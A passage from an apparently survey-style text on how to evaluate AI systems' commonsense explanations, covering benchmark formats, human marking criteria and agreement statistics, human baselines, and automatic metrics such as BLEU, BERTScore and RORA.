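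*Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) also points out that the second step gives the system the correct answer even if it chose a different one, so it never has to justify its own choice. R2C chose the right answer 65.1% of the time and the right reason 67.3% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right on 0.651 × 0.673 = 43.8% of items, and its actual score was 44.0%. Whether R2C answered a question correctly was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would choose the right reason. This is less surprising given that the researchers had trained one copy of the model to answer and another to choose reasons.

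Researchers still use VCR's lists of reasons. *MMCOMET* (2026) prompts a model to think silently, choose the reason that the picture best supports, and reply with a single letter. The letter is as easy to grade as any other multiple-choice answer, but it shows only which reason the model chose.

### Filling in a structure

With a fixed form, the system must supply the content of the explanation but has limited ways to express it. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) designed such a form in *COPA-SSE* for an enlarged version of COPA. Each line has two free-text boxes with a menu of ConceptNet relations between them, such as "causes" or "is used for". Paid workers filled in as many lines as they liked to connect a question with its right answer. In one item, a flashlight was dead, and the result is "I replaced the batteries." One highly rated explanation has three lines. The first two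 state that flashlights use batteries and that batteries create power, and the third reads, in the menu's phrasing, "Replacing batteries is a way of restoring power."

The designers chose this form as a compromise between free text and explanations that use only existing ConceptNet entries. They had inspected 1,200 free-text explanations from an earlier collection and found only a small fraction acceptable. But explanations limited to ConceptNet can fail on simple questions. One of the researchers looked there for a meaningful path between "battery" and "replace" and couldn't find one.

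Even when explanations followed a set form, people had to grade them. Five other workers rated each explanation from one to five stars, giving more stars to relevant and detailed statements. In the first round, 38% of the explanations averaged at least 3.5 stars. The researchers then paid the better workers to write more, until 98% of the 1,500 questions had at least one explanation rated that highly. The finished collection has 9,747 explanations and cost $8,651, or about 89 cents per explanation, including ratings.

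The weak entries show that the menu doesn't prevent nonsense. To explain why a girl who made a new friend was no longer lonely, one worker entered "Making is motivated by loneliness." The form makes circular explanations easy. For a team that lost because its best player was injured, someone entered "Their best player being injured causes the team to lose," which just joins the question and the answer with "causes." A system could do this for every item. The form also has no place to explain why the other option is worse, though COPA questions require comparing two options.

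COPA-SSE is more a collection of reference explanations than a test, and it did not have models fill in the form. It did train T5, a family of language models from Google, to predict the star ratings. The largest version's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and at 0.52 when it was given neither the question nor the answer. Much of what earned stars was therefore visible in the explanation's wording alone, so a system might earn them by sounding detailed.

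Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, went further and left no free text at all. Their benchmark, TRIP, consists of pairs of short stories that differ in one sentence, which makes one of them physically impossible. In one pair, Ann sits down, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. She then writes in the book in one version and hears the telephone ring in the other. The system has to complete three steps:

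1. Choose the plausible story.
2. Identify the two sentences that conflict in the other story, here the unplugging and the ringing.
3. State the physical conditions behind the conflict, here that the telephone has no power after Ann unplugs it but needs power to ring.

In the last step, the system chooses from 20 attributes, such as whether a thing has power, is solid or is wet. A program can grade all three steps against labels that people prepared in advance. Each step counts only if the earlier ones are also right, so the score never rises from one step to the next.

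| System | Right story | Story and conflicting sentences | Story, sentences and physical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.5% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| BERT | 70.9% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| RoBERTa | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% |

RoBERTa chose the right story in about 73 of every 100 pairs, but could also find the conflicting sentences in only 19 of them and the physical states in only nine. The physical states are almost impossible to guess, which is the main advantage of a detailed form over a list. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) reports that by 2022 the best systems chose the right story almost every time, but the highest scores were 77.3% for finding the conflicting sentences and 32.4% for finding the physical states.

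The training experiments are more worrying for anyone who relies on the answer. When Storks and colleagues trained RoBERTa only to choose the right story, it scored up to 97%, while no system in the study that also had to support its choice scored above 79%. RoBERTa may have found shortcuts in the stories, though the experiment can't confirm this. They also trained BERT on all the steps at once, and then again without any reward for choosing the right story. Dropping that reward lowered its score for choosing the story from 78.3% to 73.9%, but raised its score for identifying the conflicting sentences from 2.8% to 28.0%. Training a system for its answer score may therefore make its explanations worse.

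The form gives the system hints that a blank page would not. For example, a box labelled "power" suggests that power might matter. The marking rule is also lenient. A system must state at least one condition that holds after the first conflicting sentence and at least one that the second sentence requires, and all the conditions it states must be correct. But as worded, the rule doesn't require these conditions to conflict with each other, so a system might pass by stating only a few conditions that are correct but irrelevant.

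A form can cause false fails too. Someone might reasonably explain that an unplugged telephone can't receive a call, without thinking about power. The labels for this item mention only power, so a system that reasoned this way would have to restate its explanation in terms of power to get credit.

*World Models in Words* (2026) reports a similar test on much newer models. In it, models that handle images give an answer and also state the physical conditions they see and how these change. The rate of hidden inconsistency, which is roughly how often a correct answer comes with a faulty account of the physics, was 31% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 24% for the more recent GPT-5.5. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.5's description of the scene with a correct one in a standard format, its accuracy fell by seven percentage points. They suspect that the unfamiliar format disrupted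 the model's way of checking its work. If so, the required format may cause some of the errors in a structured test.

### Writing freely

The SemEval organisers also had systems write a reason for the same kind of nonsensical statement, without any options. Three paid workers marked 100 explanations from each system on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ungrammatical, incomprehensible or unrelated to the statement |
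| 1 | Only negates or paraphrases the statement |
| 2 | Relevant and appropriate, with small faults, or a negation where a proper reason is hard to write |
| 3 | A solid explanation of why the statement makes no sense |

People averaged 2.58 for the reasons they wrote, and the best system averaged 2.10. The team that came second at choosing reasons from a list scored 94.8% on that task, against 97.8% for people, but its system averaged only 1.74 when it had to write them. The choosing scores alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The lists may have contained clues to the right answer, or writing a reason may be harder than recognising one, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

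The easiest trick in this format is to add "not". "John cannot put an elephant into the fridge" gets at least 1 point out of 3, although it explains nothing. A score of 1 is therefore closer to the bottom of the scale than 0. Counting from 0, the best system scored 81% of the human average, but counting from 1 it scored only 70%. The organisers also used a measure of word overlap, which would have ranked a plain copy of the statement fourth out of 18. The workers who wrote the reference explanations were also told not to insert "not" or "can't", and not to use the pattern "XXX is not for YYY".

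In the benchmark *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021), the explanation is the whole answer. A program turned sentences from five-sentence stories into 30,519 questions about why characters did things, and three people answered each question. In one story, Cam takes a pizza home and finds that the store hasn't cut it. Asked why Cam ordered a pizza, one person answered "Cam was hungry," though the story never mentions hunger. For 29% of the questions, at least two of the three people reported that the answer wasn't in the text.

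Three raters judge on a five-point scale whether each answer is valid and makes sense given the story. On the test questions, most raters accepted about 95% of the answers that people wrote. Two models of the time, T5 and UnifiedQA, did much worse, especially when the story didn't contain the answer.

The models relied mainly on copying. In 59% of T5's answers, more than nine-tenths of the words came from the story. Graders can't treat all copying as cheating, because the story often gives the reason. For example, one story says that Sandra visited the polar bears on her lunch break and took pictures, and a person explained the visit by saying she wanted to take pictures. The same heavy overlap occurred in 35% of people's answers, although the instructions told them not to copy. It makes more sense to report separate scores for questions like the one about Cam, where copying can't help.

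A more fluent system could use stock motives instead. "He was hungry" or "she wanted to have fun" would explain much of what people do in everyday stories, and a rater who only judges whether an answer is plausible has little reason to reject them. Newer models can write such sentences, so they could do well on a test that T5 did badly on because it copied, even with little understanding of the story.

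Good answers also vary widely. For most TellMeWhy questions, the three people wrote clearly different answers, with an average word overlap of 26%. A designer who chooses free text therefore can't expect to specify the right explanation in advance, the way TRIP does.

Free text, however, can show whether a system can produce a reason it hasn't been shown, and can reveal mistakes that the designer would never have listed as an answer option. One of GPT-2's reasons for Charlie's gratitude was that Charlie had encouraged Charlie to take up a challenge, which suggests that the model had mixed up the people involved. On a multiple-choice test, the same confusion would appear only as a wrong choice.

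Free text can also expose a problem with the item. In a COPA question about loose documents, the expected result is "I paper clipped them together", and the wrong option is "I kept them in a secure place". A system that chose the secure place might explain that loose papers are easy to lose and these ones could be important. That reasoning is sensible, and a designer who read it might rewrite the question. The system could not have expressed it by choosing from a list of reasons for using paper clips, or by filling in a form that only connects the question with the expected answer.

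Work on VCR has also moved in this direction. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) argues that choosing among options is hard to apply to more general uses, and has models write both the answer and the explanation.

A designer can also use two forms on the same items, for example by having a system write a reason and then choose one from a list. If it chooses well but writes badly, the list may make the correct reason easy to spot. The writing has to come first because the list can contain a reference answer. In the SemEval task, the correct option was also one of the three reference explanations, so the organisers warned teams not to use the multiple-choice reasons when writing their own.

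## Setting criteria and marking by hand

Brassard (2025) notes in *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* that researchers have no agreed set of rules for telling good free-text explanations from bad ones. The SemEval organisers gave each explanation a single mark from 0 to 3. This is quick, but a 0 could mean that the explanation was ungrammatical or that it had nothing to do with the statement. Marking several qualities separately takes longer, but it shows what is wrong with an explanation and which qualities markers can't agree on.

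### Eight criteria and one frisbee

In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had people mark explanations on eight criteria, mainly to test whether language models could mark them instead. The explanations justify answers to questions from CommonsenseQA and an enlarged version of COPA.

| Criterion | What the marker decides | Possible marks |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer the explanation justifies | One of the options, or none |
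| Overall | How good the explanation is as a whole | 1 to 5 stars |
| Well-written | Whether it is coherent, grammatical and fluent | Yes, no |
| Related | Whether it is relevant to the question and answers | Yes, no |
| Factual | Whether its facts are generally true | Yes, no, not applicable |
| New information | How much it adds in support of the answer | None, some, sufficient, ample |
| Unnecessary information | Whether it has any needless statements | Yes, no |
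| Contrastive | Whether it clearly shows the difference between the answers | Yes, no |

One CommonsenseQA question is about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The options are outside, a park, a roof, a tree and the air, and the right answer is the air. One person explained this with "A frisbee floats on air." Another wrote that a frisbee is a concave plastic disc for skimming through the air, so it will most likely be in the air during play. They added that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, but on a roof or in a tree only after play. The marks below are illustrations and don't come from ACORN.

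Most markers would say the short explanation supports "air". A strict one might choose "none", because a frisbee's ability to float doesn't make the air a more likely place than the park. Researchers can compare this mark with the system's answer. If a system answered "park" and then wrote that a frisbee floats on air, the mark wouldn't match the answer. Brassard calls a match necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

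For the overall rating, one marker might give the short explanation three stars for getting to the point in five words, and another might give it two for ignoring four of the options. Markers should find it easier to decide whether it is well written, but "floats on air" is a slightly odd phrase, and with a yes-or-no mark they must either overlook it or fail the whole sentence. Both explanations are clearly related to the question. Markers would be more likely to disagree if someone had written "People play frisbee in parks," which is relevant but supports the wrong answer.

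It can be hard to decide whether an explanation is "factual". A frisbee stays up only while it is moving fast enough, so a literal marker would say it doesn't float, but a marker who accepts everyday speech would say it does. The longer explanation also contains a false statement, since a frisbee can get stuck in a tree. The form has no rule for whether one such error should fail an explanation that is otherwise true. Markers can also disagree about omissions. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two sets of marks for 50 texts and found that disagreements about factual accuracy typically arose when one marker treated an omission as a factual gap and the other didn't.

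The answer already contains the word "air", so the short explanation adds only the idea of floating. A marker could count that as "none" or "some" new information. Most readers don't need the word "concave" in the longer explanation, but a marker who knows that the shape helps the disc fly might want to keep it.

The short explanation isn't contrastive. The longer one deals with the roof and the tree, but it rejects "outside" and "park" only because a frisbee can be there when nobody is playing. A frisbee in play is nearly always outside too, so a careful marker could object that the explanation hasn't shown why "air" is the better answer. The objection reveals a weakness in the question, which the form has nowhere to record, so a comment box would help.

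### How much ACORN's markers agreed

Five people marked each of ACORN's 3,500 explanations on all eight criteria, which makes 140,000 marks. Brassard and colleagues measured marker agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the markers always agreed, and an alpha of 0 means they agreed no more than randomly shuffled marks would.

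| Criterion | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Supports | 0.866 |
| Contrastive | 0.784 |
| Related | 0.655 |
| Overall | 0.613 |
| New information | 0.442 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.433 |
| Factual | 0.399 |
| Well-written | 0.365 |

The markers therefore had about 13% of the disagreement expected by chance on "supports", but about 64% on "well-written". Poor recruitment probably doesn't explain the disagreement. About 700 people took a qualifying test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers chose 28 of them by hand. They also used the trial rounds to fix several problems in the guidelines.

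Markers agreed most when they had to look for something definite, such as which option the explanation favours, and mostly agreed less when they had to decide how much was enough. The high agreement on "contrastive" may also be partly due to the choice of explanations. In some of ACORN's sources about 95% of explanations were contrastive, and in the rest almost none were, so there were probably few borderline cases. Markers might agree less about explanations that rule out only some of the wrong options.

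To get a single mark for each criterion, the researchers took the most common of the five ratings and chose the better one in a tie. An explanation rated two, two, three, four and four stars would get four, which seems generous. But Brassard and colleagues also published every individual rating, so anyone who prefers another rule can apply it. They acknowledge that the majority's mark isn't necessarily correct.

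### When the reference explanations are bad

A designer might avoid some of these arguments by giving markers a reference explanation for each item, but only if the references are good.

"A frisbee floats on air" comes from CoS-E, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed paid online workers each question with its right answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. A program rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or just copied part of the question or an option. The researchers also replaced stock phrases, such as that the answer "is the only option that is correct". Only one person explained each item, and Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations were still noisy after these checks.

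Some CoS-E explanations don't explain the answer. To explain why applying for a job results in being employed, one worker wrote "being employed applying for job". To explain why a cat can meow, another wrote "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". Both satisfy the four-word rule. When ACORN's markers rated 500 CoS-E explanations, the average was 1.89 stars out of five. Bad grammar was only a small part of the problem. After a language model rewrote 250 of them to read more fluently, markers considered 72% well written, compared with 34% for the originals, but the average rating was still only 2.06.

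Rajani and colleagues collected the explanations mainly to train models. With the human explanations available during both training and testing, BERT's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from about 64% to 90%. It scored 84.5% even when given the explanations without the questions. But the writers knew the right answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it, so these scores are less impressive than they look. A text can therefore help a model choose an answer without showing a reader why the answer is right.

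Marking explanations against CoS-E's would fail some good ones. *WT5?!* (2020) reports that explanations its researchers wrote by hand shared very little wording with CoS-E's, largely because CoS-E's were so poor. Online workers also rated explanations from the researchers' model as correct more often than CoS-E's.

In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues tried to fix this with a new collection called ECQA, the source of the longer frisbee explanation. They decided that an explanation should include everything necessary and nothing redundant, show why the other options are wrong or less suitable, and read as coherent prose. Annotators at a private firm first listed simple facts for the right option and against each wrong one, then combined them into a paragraph. They did this for 10,962 questions, averaging about two facts for the right option and four against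 the others. The paragraphs average about 50 words, compared with seven in CoS-E.

Three judges compared explanations from ECQA and CoS-E on 100 questions. They preferred ECQA's explanation overall 92.33% of the time and CoS-E's 0.33% of the time. In a separate check of ECQA alone, the facts for the right answer got full marks on 83% of the questions, but the facts against the wrong answers got full marks on only 67%.

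This difference isn't surprising, because some wrong options give an annotator almost nothing to argue against. One question is about what people do early in the day, and the right answer is to eat eggs. The annotator rejected skydiving by writing "Skydive is an irrelevant answer," which doesn't give a reason. Requiring a fact against every wrong option probably encourages such filler. It might be better to require a reason against only the most tempting one.

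ACORN's markers also liked ECQA less than the direct comparison would suggest. They gave it 3.05 stars on average, well above CoS-E but slightly below the 3.20 they gave to explanations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. About 96% of the ECQA explanations contrasted the options, but only about 1% of GPT-3.5's did. People who rate an explanation as a whole may not reward the quality that the designer cares about most.

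### Markers who agree and are wrong

Many studies of explanations report marker agreement as kappa, which also corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the markers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two markers agree on 92 out of 100 explanations. If each passes half of the explanations, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84. If each passes 94, *p*ₑ rises to about 0.89 and kappa falls to 0.29. Aggarwal and colleagues left kappa out of their comparison because their judges almost always preferred the same collection, which makes chance agreement high. High chance agreement may also have lowered ACORN's alpha for "factual", where 84% of the majority marks were "yes". A designer should therefore publish the raw agreement and the share of passes along with the chance-corrected figure.

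A high kappa can mislead too. WinoWhy's markers agreed 91.49% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.880. With two possible marks, *p*ₑ is essentially never below 0.5, so the usual formula gives a kappa of at most 0.83 for that level of agreement. The researchers probably calculated theirs some other way. Even 0.83 would be very good for such a subjective task.

He and colleagues then looked at the reasons that these markers had accepted for the trophy item. Three of them complete the sentence "it" refers to the trophy because:

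- "the brown suitcase is too large"
- "it is a game"
- "The trophy is not fit into the suitcase"

WinoWhy counted all three reasons as correct, even though the one about the large suitcase contradicts the right answer, the one about a game is irrelevant, and the last is circular because it only repeats that the trophy doesn't fit.

At least four of the five markers had to accept a reason for it to pass, so a few random slips are unlikely to account for this. If each marker had a 10% chance of passing a bad reason by mistake, independently of the others, four or more would pass it only about once in 2,200 cases. The markers more likely made the same mistake, which their agreement would not reveal. Perhaps they took "reasonable" to mean that the sentence sounded sensible, or several of them were hurrying.

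He et al. had a rival dataset to promote and chose these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were. When six students checked the rival dataset, they agreed with its labels 93.86% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.8772, almost the same as WinoWhy's. The two kappas alone therefore give no reason to trust one dataset more than the other.

Some quality controls may make this worse. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2022), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues discarded a worker's marks if the worker was unreasonably fast or if leaving those marks out substantially improved agreement. The speed rule makes sense. The agreement rule would remove careless markers, but it could also remove the only person who noticed that "it is a game" explains nothing.

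### How well people explain

The reference explanations in CoS-E might be bad because online workers had little reason to try hard, but motivated people also struggle to explain what they know. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) reviews the psychology research and warns researchers against assuming that human explanations are correct.

One problem is that predicting something takes less understanding than explaining it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Tan suggests that common sense may be similar. People know they shouldn't slap a stranger, but may not be able to derive this from a theory of morality. People are also often wrong about how they reached a judgment, and everyday explanations leave out most of the steps. Davis made a similar point with his example of a sack of potatoes.

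Some of these problems matter more than others for a benchmark. If the designer only wants a good reason for the answer, it doesn't matter whether the writer thought of that reason when answering. Missing steps matter more, because the marker has to decide which ones a reader can fill in. Tan also points out that people can write explanations for wrong answers, so producing an explanation proves very little.

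Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, asked people to explain the 500 easiest and 500 hardest sentences from Winogrande, along with 100 of medium difficulty. They measured difficulty by training RoBERTa on the sentences and averaging, over the course of training, the probability it gave to each right answer. Each explanation had to use a general rule with X and Y in place of the two options, such as "If X is larger than Y, then X does not fit in Y." This stopped people from just repeating the answer.

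Three markers judged whether each rule was grammatical, whether it supported the answer, and whether it would apply to other cases. Only about two-thirds of the rules people wrote for the hard sentences generalised. In one of these sentences, a person wonders how a ball broke a window, because the window was hard. The writer's rule was roughly that if it's surprising that Y broke X, then X must have been hard. This explains the sentence, but it isn't very useful common sense.

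The markers also agreed less about the hard sentences. Alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.43 for whether a rule supported the answer and from 0.45 to 0.37 for whether it generalised. Human scores may therefore be lower and less certain on the items most useful for telling good systems apart. Some of this may reflect bad items, since the sentences a model never learns include some with the wrong answer in the key. Saha and colleagues discarded any sentences where the writer disagreed with the key.

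People still did better than GPT-3, an OpenAI language model first released in 2020. On easy sentences, GPT-3's rules supported the answer about as well as people's rules did, but people's rules applied more widely. On hard sentences, people's rules were clearly better in both respects. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so this comparison is weak evidence of how current systems would do.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that people often prefer a machine's explanations to human ones. They gave GPT-3 the right answers to 250 CommonsenseQA questions and some good explanations to imitate, then had three workers compare each of its explanations with a human one from the CoS-E or ECQA dataset. The workers preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's 79% of the time and CoS-E's 7% of the time; the rest were ties. In the comparison with ECQA, they preferred GPT-3's 46% of the time and ECQA's 45%.

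But the workers didn't always prefer the better explanation. For the question about applying for a job, GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." This is circular and adds only that the outcome is positive. The ECQA annotator wrote that an interview follows the application and leads to the job, which at least supplies a missing step. Two of the three workers preferred GPT-3's version.

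The experiment put ECQA at a slight disadvantage. The workers didn't see the wrong options, because Wiegreffe and colleagues had found it hard to judge explanations fairly when another option also seemed right. Much of an ECQA explanation is about those options, so that part may have looked irrelevant to the workers. Hiding the wrong options is a sensible way to keep disputes about the answer key from affecting the marks, unless the explanation is supposed to compare the options.

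In a separate study, workers rated explanations on seven qualities, including acceptability. All three workers accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, while at least two accepted 77.9%. Whether most of the explanations count as acceptable therefore depends on whether all three workers must agree or only two.

It also isn't clear what the workers meant by "acceptable". Across all the explanations in the study, acceptability was most closely related to grammar, with a correlation of 0.31, and hardly related to new information, at 0.05. In ACORN, by contrast, when the researchers trained a program to predict the overall rating from the other marks, new information accounted for 58% of its predictive power and good writing for 7%. The studies used different explanations, scales and statistics, which may account for much of the difference. Still, one group's overall mark can't substitute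 for another's.

### People have to take the same test

If people's explanations are often incomplete, a system's explanation score means little without a human score to compare it with. Suppose a system gives acceptable explanations for 60% of the items. This looks poor if people manage 95%, but if people manage only 65% under the same rules, it would be unfair to say that the system lacks common sense.

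The human score depends heavily on who writes the explanations and what they are asked to write. On ACORN's form, the CoS-E writers averaged 1.89 stars and the ECQA annotators 3.05 for explaining questions from the same benchmark. For the COPA questions, Brassard and colleagues chose writers based on sample explanations, paid them about $20 an hour, and told them to focus on the key difference between the options. Their explanations averaged 4.32 stars. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.21 on COPA questions, slightly below these writers but above ECQA's annotators and far above CoS-E's writers. A paper could present any of these as a comparison with "human performance".

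None of them is quite a human score for the test, either, because the people who wrote for CoS-E and ECQA already knew the right answers, whereas GPT-3.5 had to work them out. For a fair comparison, people have to answer each question without the key and then explain their own answer, with the same instructions and length limit as the system. The markers should get the human and machine explanations in random order without knowing which is which. They should also apply the same rule to both, and not fill in missing steps for a person that they wouldn't fill in for a machine. The designer should publish how the people were recruited, because a score from 20 graduate students doesn't measure the same thing as one from 20 hurried online workers.

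### A working procedure

Marking should start with a pilot. Two people independently mark about 40 explanations, including some written by humans and some bad ones, and then discuss every difference. For the frisbee item, they might decide that loose everyday wording counts as true, and that an explanation fails on facts only if the answer depends on the false part. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) shows why someone who didn't design the criteria should take part. There, a colleague who hadn't been involved in the workshops behind the criteria applied them. One misunderstanding could be cleared up with a phrase such as "at least one section", but other criteria turned out to be too vague.

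The pilot matters even more if a language model wrote the criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced markers had to choose the better of two responses, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 92.0% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61.0% with criteria written by a model.

Next, the designer trains the markers and tests them on explanations with known faults. The test should check more than whether they are paying attention. In the first round of Wiegreffe and colleagues' qualifying exam, 17 people scored between 5 and 14 out of 18, and the researchers later set the pass mark at the median of 11. They also had workers judge an explanation's grammar and truth before seeing the question. This order is worth copying because a familiar right answer can make a weak explanation look better.

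Two markers then mark every explanation without seeing each other's marks. Where they differ, a third person adjudicates by reading both markers' reasons and deciding the mark. If the dispute shows that a rule is unclear, the designer should rewrite it and have the markers redo the items it affects. The designer should calculate the published agreement figure from the marks given before adjudication, since adjudication settles every disagreement.

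To check whether markers are accurate as well as consistent, the designer can hide deliberately bad explanations among the real ones. If the markers pass 5 out of 25, the estimated false pass rate is 20%. With only 25 bad explanations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 39%, so a large benchmark should include more. The designer can measure false fails in the same way by hiding good explanations in unusual forms.

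Marking 500 items at ACORN's level of detail, with five markers and eight criteria, takes 500 × 5 × 8 = 20,000 judgments for each system. A human score based on one explanation per item takes another 20,000. ACORN paid 25 cents per task, which allows about 45 seconds at its target wage of $20 an hour. If each task covers one explanation, marking a single system would take about 31 hours and cost $625, not counting training or adjudication.

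Two markers and three criteria would need only 3,000 judgments, or 1,500 pairs. If the markers disagreed on 15% of the pairs, adjudication would add 225 judgments, bringing the total to about a sixth of the work. "Supports", "factual" and "new information" would be reasonable criteria to keep. Markers who applied them properly would have caught all three bad reasons in the trophy example. The reason about the large suitcase supports the wrong answer, the one about the game supports neither answer, and the one saying the trophy doesn't fit adds nothing new.

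## Marking by computer

At ACORN's level of detail, people need about 31 hours to mark one system's explanations for 500 questions. A developer who tests a new version every week needs a program to do most of the marking. The program can compare each explanation with a reference explanation, measure how much the explanation helps a second model answer the question, or give the explanation to a language model with marking instructions. Researchers have tried all three methods on commonsense questions, but much of the most detailed evidence about errors comes from jokes, mathematics, medicine or pictures, where the error rates may be different.

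### Comparing the text with a reference

The simplest program counts the words that an explanation shares with the reference. If the texts have *a* and *b* words and share *m* of them, then

overlap = 2*m* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The score is 0 if the explanation and the reference share no words and 1 if they use exactly the same words. For example, the reference for the trophy item might be "A trophy that is larger than the suitcase cannot fit inside it," which has 12 words.

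| Explanation | Words | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The suitcase has less room than the trophy takes up." | 10 | 4 | 8 ÷ 22 = 0.36 |
| "A trophy that is smaller than the suitcase cannot fit inside it." | 12 | 11 | 22 ÷ 24 = 0.92 |

The sound paraphrase scores far lower than a false sentence that copies the reference but swaps one word for its opposite. BLEU, a popular measure from machine translation, widens the gap because it also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. By its original formula, the false sentence scores 0.73 and the paraphrase scores 0, because the paraphrase shares no run of three words with the reference. Extra references help a little, since one of them may resemble a good answer. But people's answers to the TellMeWhy questions overlapped by only 26% on average, so a designer would need many references.

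Newer measures are designed to compare meanings. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, then matches the words whose numbers are most alike. It can give some credit for "has less room" where the reference has "cannot fit". But "larger" and "smaller" appear in much the same contexts, so it would probably still give the false sentence a high score. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of texts to predict the rating a new text would get.

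Two studies outside common sense compared such measures with human ratings of explanations. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) used explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events change the probability of others. BLEURT's scores matched the ratings distinctly better than BLEU's, according to the summary in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021). *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which is about hate speech, found a rank correlation of 0.5 between BLEURT and people's ratings of how informative an explanation was, and 0.41 for how clear it was. A rank correlation is 1 if the measure and the people put the explanations in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

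*e-ViL* (2021) comes closer, because some of its 3,566 explanations are for questions from VCR, the test with film stills. The highest correlation between any measure and the human ratings was 0.293, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in how people ranked the explanations. On VCR alone, BLEU and two similar measures had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The researchers suggest that VCR explanations can be worded in more ways because they are more complex or speculative than the others.

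These measures mostly detect good English. On ECQA, *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore matched people's judgments of grammar well, but clearly differed from their judgments of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. People often approved of explanations with low BLEU scores. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model added details that weren't in the picture, and its scores didn't reflect this. Current models rarely make grammar mistakes, so a measure that mainly tracks grammar does little to distinguish them.

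Researchers still use automatic scores to mark explanations. In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* used BLEU and BERTScore to mark explanations of nonsensical statements from the SemEval competition. One family of its models scored at most 10.6 out of 100 on BLEU. That score is hard to interpret because a plain copy of the statement would have come fourth of 18 in the competition itself. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) calls BLEU too harsh for this task, and also had three people compare 100 explanations.

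Word overlap is more useful for detecting copying. A program can compare an explanation with the question instead of a reference, and send near-copies to a person to check.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A program can also ignore the wording and check whether the explanation is any use. It gives a second model the question, first alone and then with the explanation, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the right answer:

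added information = log *p*(answer, given question and explanation) − log *p*(answer, given question)

Suppose a question has five options and the second model gives the right one a probability of 0.2. If the explanation raises this to 0.8, it scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. An explanation that changes nothing scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0. This method needs no reference explanation, and if there is one, a paraphrase of it can score just as well.

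The weakness of this method is leakage, which happens when an explanation gives away the answer without supporting it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a CommonsenseQA question that asks which town is known for disco, for which the key gives Rio de Janeiro. The sentence "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" raises the probability of that answer from 0.2 to almost 1, so it adds about log(1 ÷ 0.2) = 1.61 to the score, the most that any explanation could add. A real explanation scores lower if it leaves the second model slightly unsure.

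Deleting the answer's name wouldn't solve this, because the remaining words can give it away. If a gap comes just before a verb, for instance, the grammar may show that the missing word was "didn't". RORA, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, has three stages:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and the program finds the words it relies on most. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
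2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each of the possible answers in turn. The rest of the explanation stays much the same.
3. The second model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for using clues that work in some versions and fail in others. It therefore learns to ignore the leaked words, and the program uses it to calculate the added information.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on CommonsenseQA, using human-written explanations from ECQA and CoS-E and some deliberately empty ones. The table compares RORA's scores with a simpler measure, the gain in a second model's accuracy.

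| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA's explanation | 0.425 | 1.30 |
| ECQA's explanation, then "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" | 0.432 | 1.33 |
| "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" | 0.432 | 0.025 |
| "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco" | 0.402 | 0.325 |
| CoS-E's explanation | 0.235 | 0.398 |

Stating the answer raises accuracy as much as explaining it. RORA gives a bare answer almost no credit, and doesn't lower the score of a good explanation that also states the answer. It scores CoS-E's explanations only slightly higher than a sentence that joins the question to the answer, which fits the low ratings ACORN's markers gave them.

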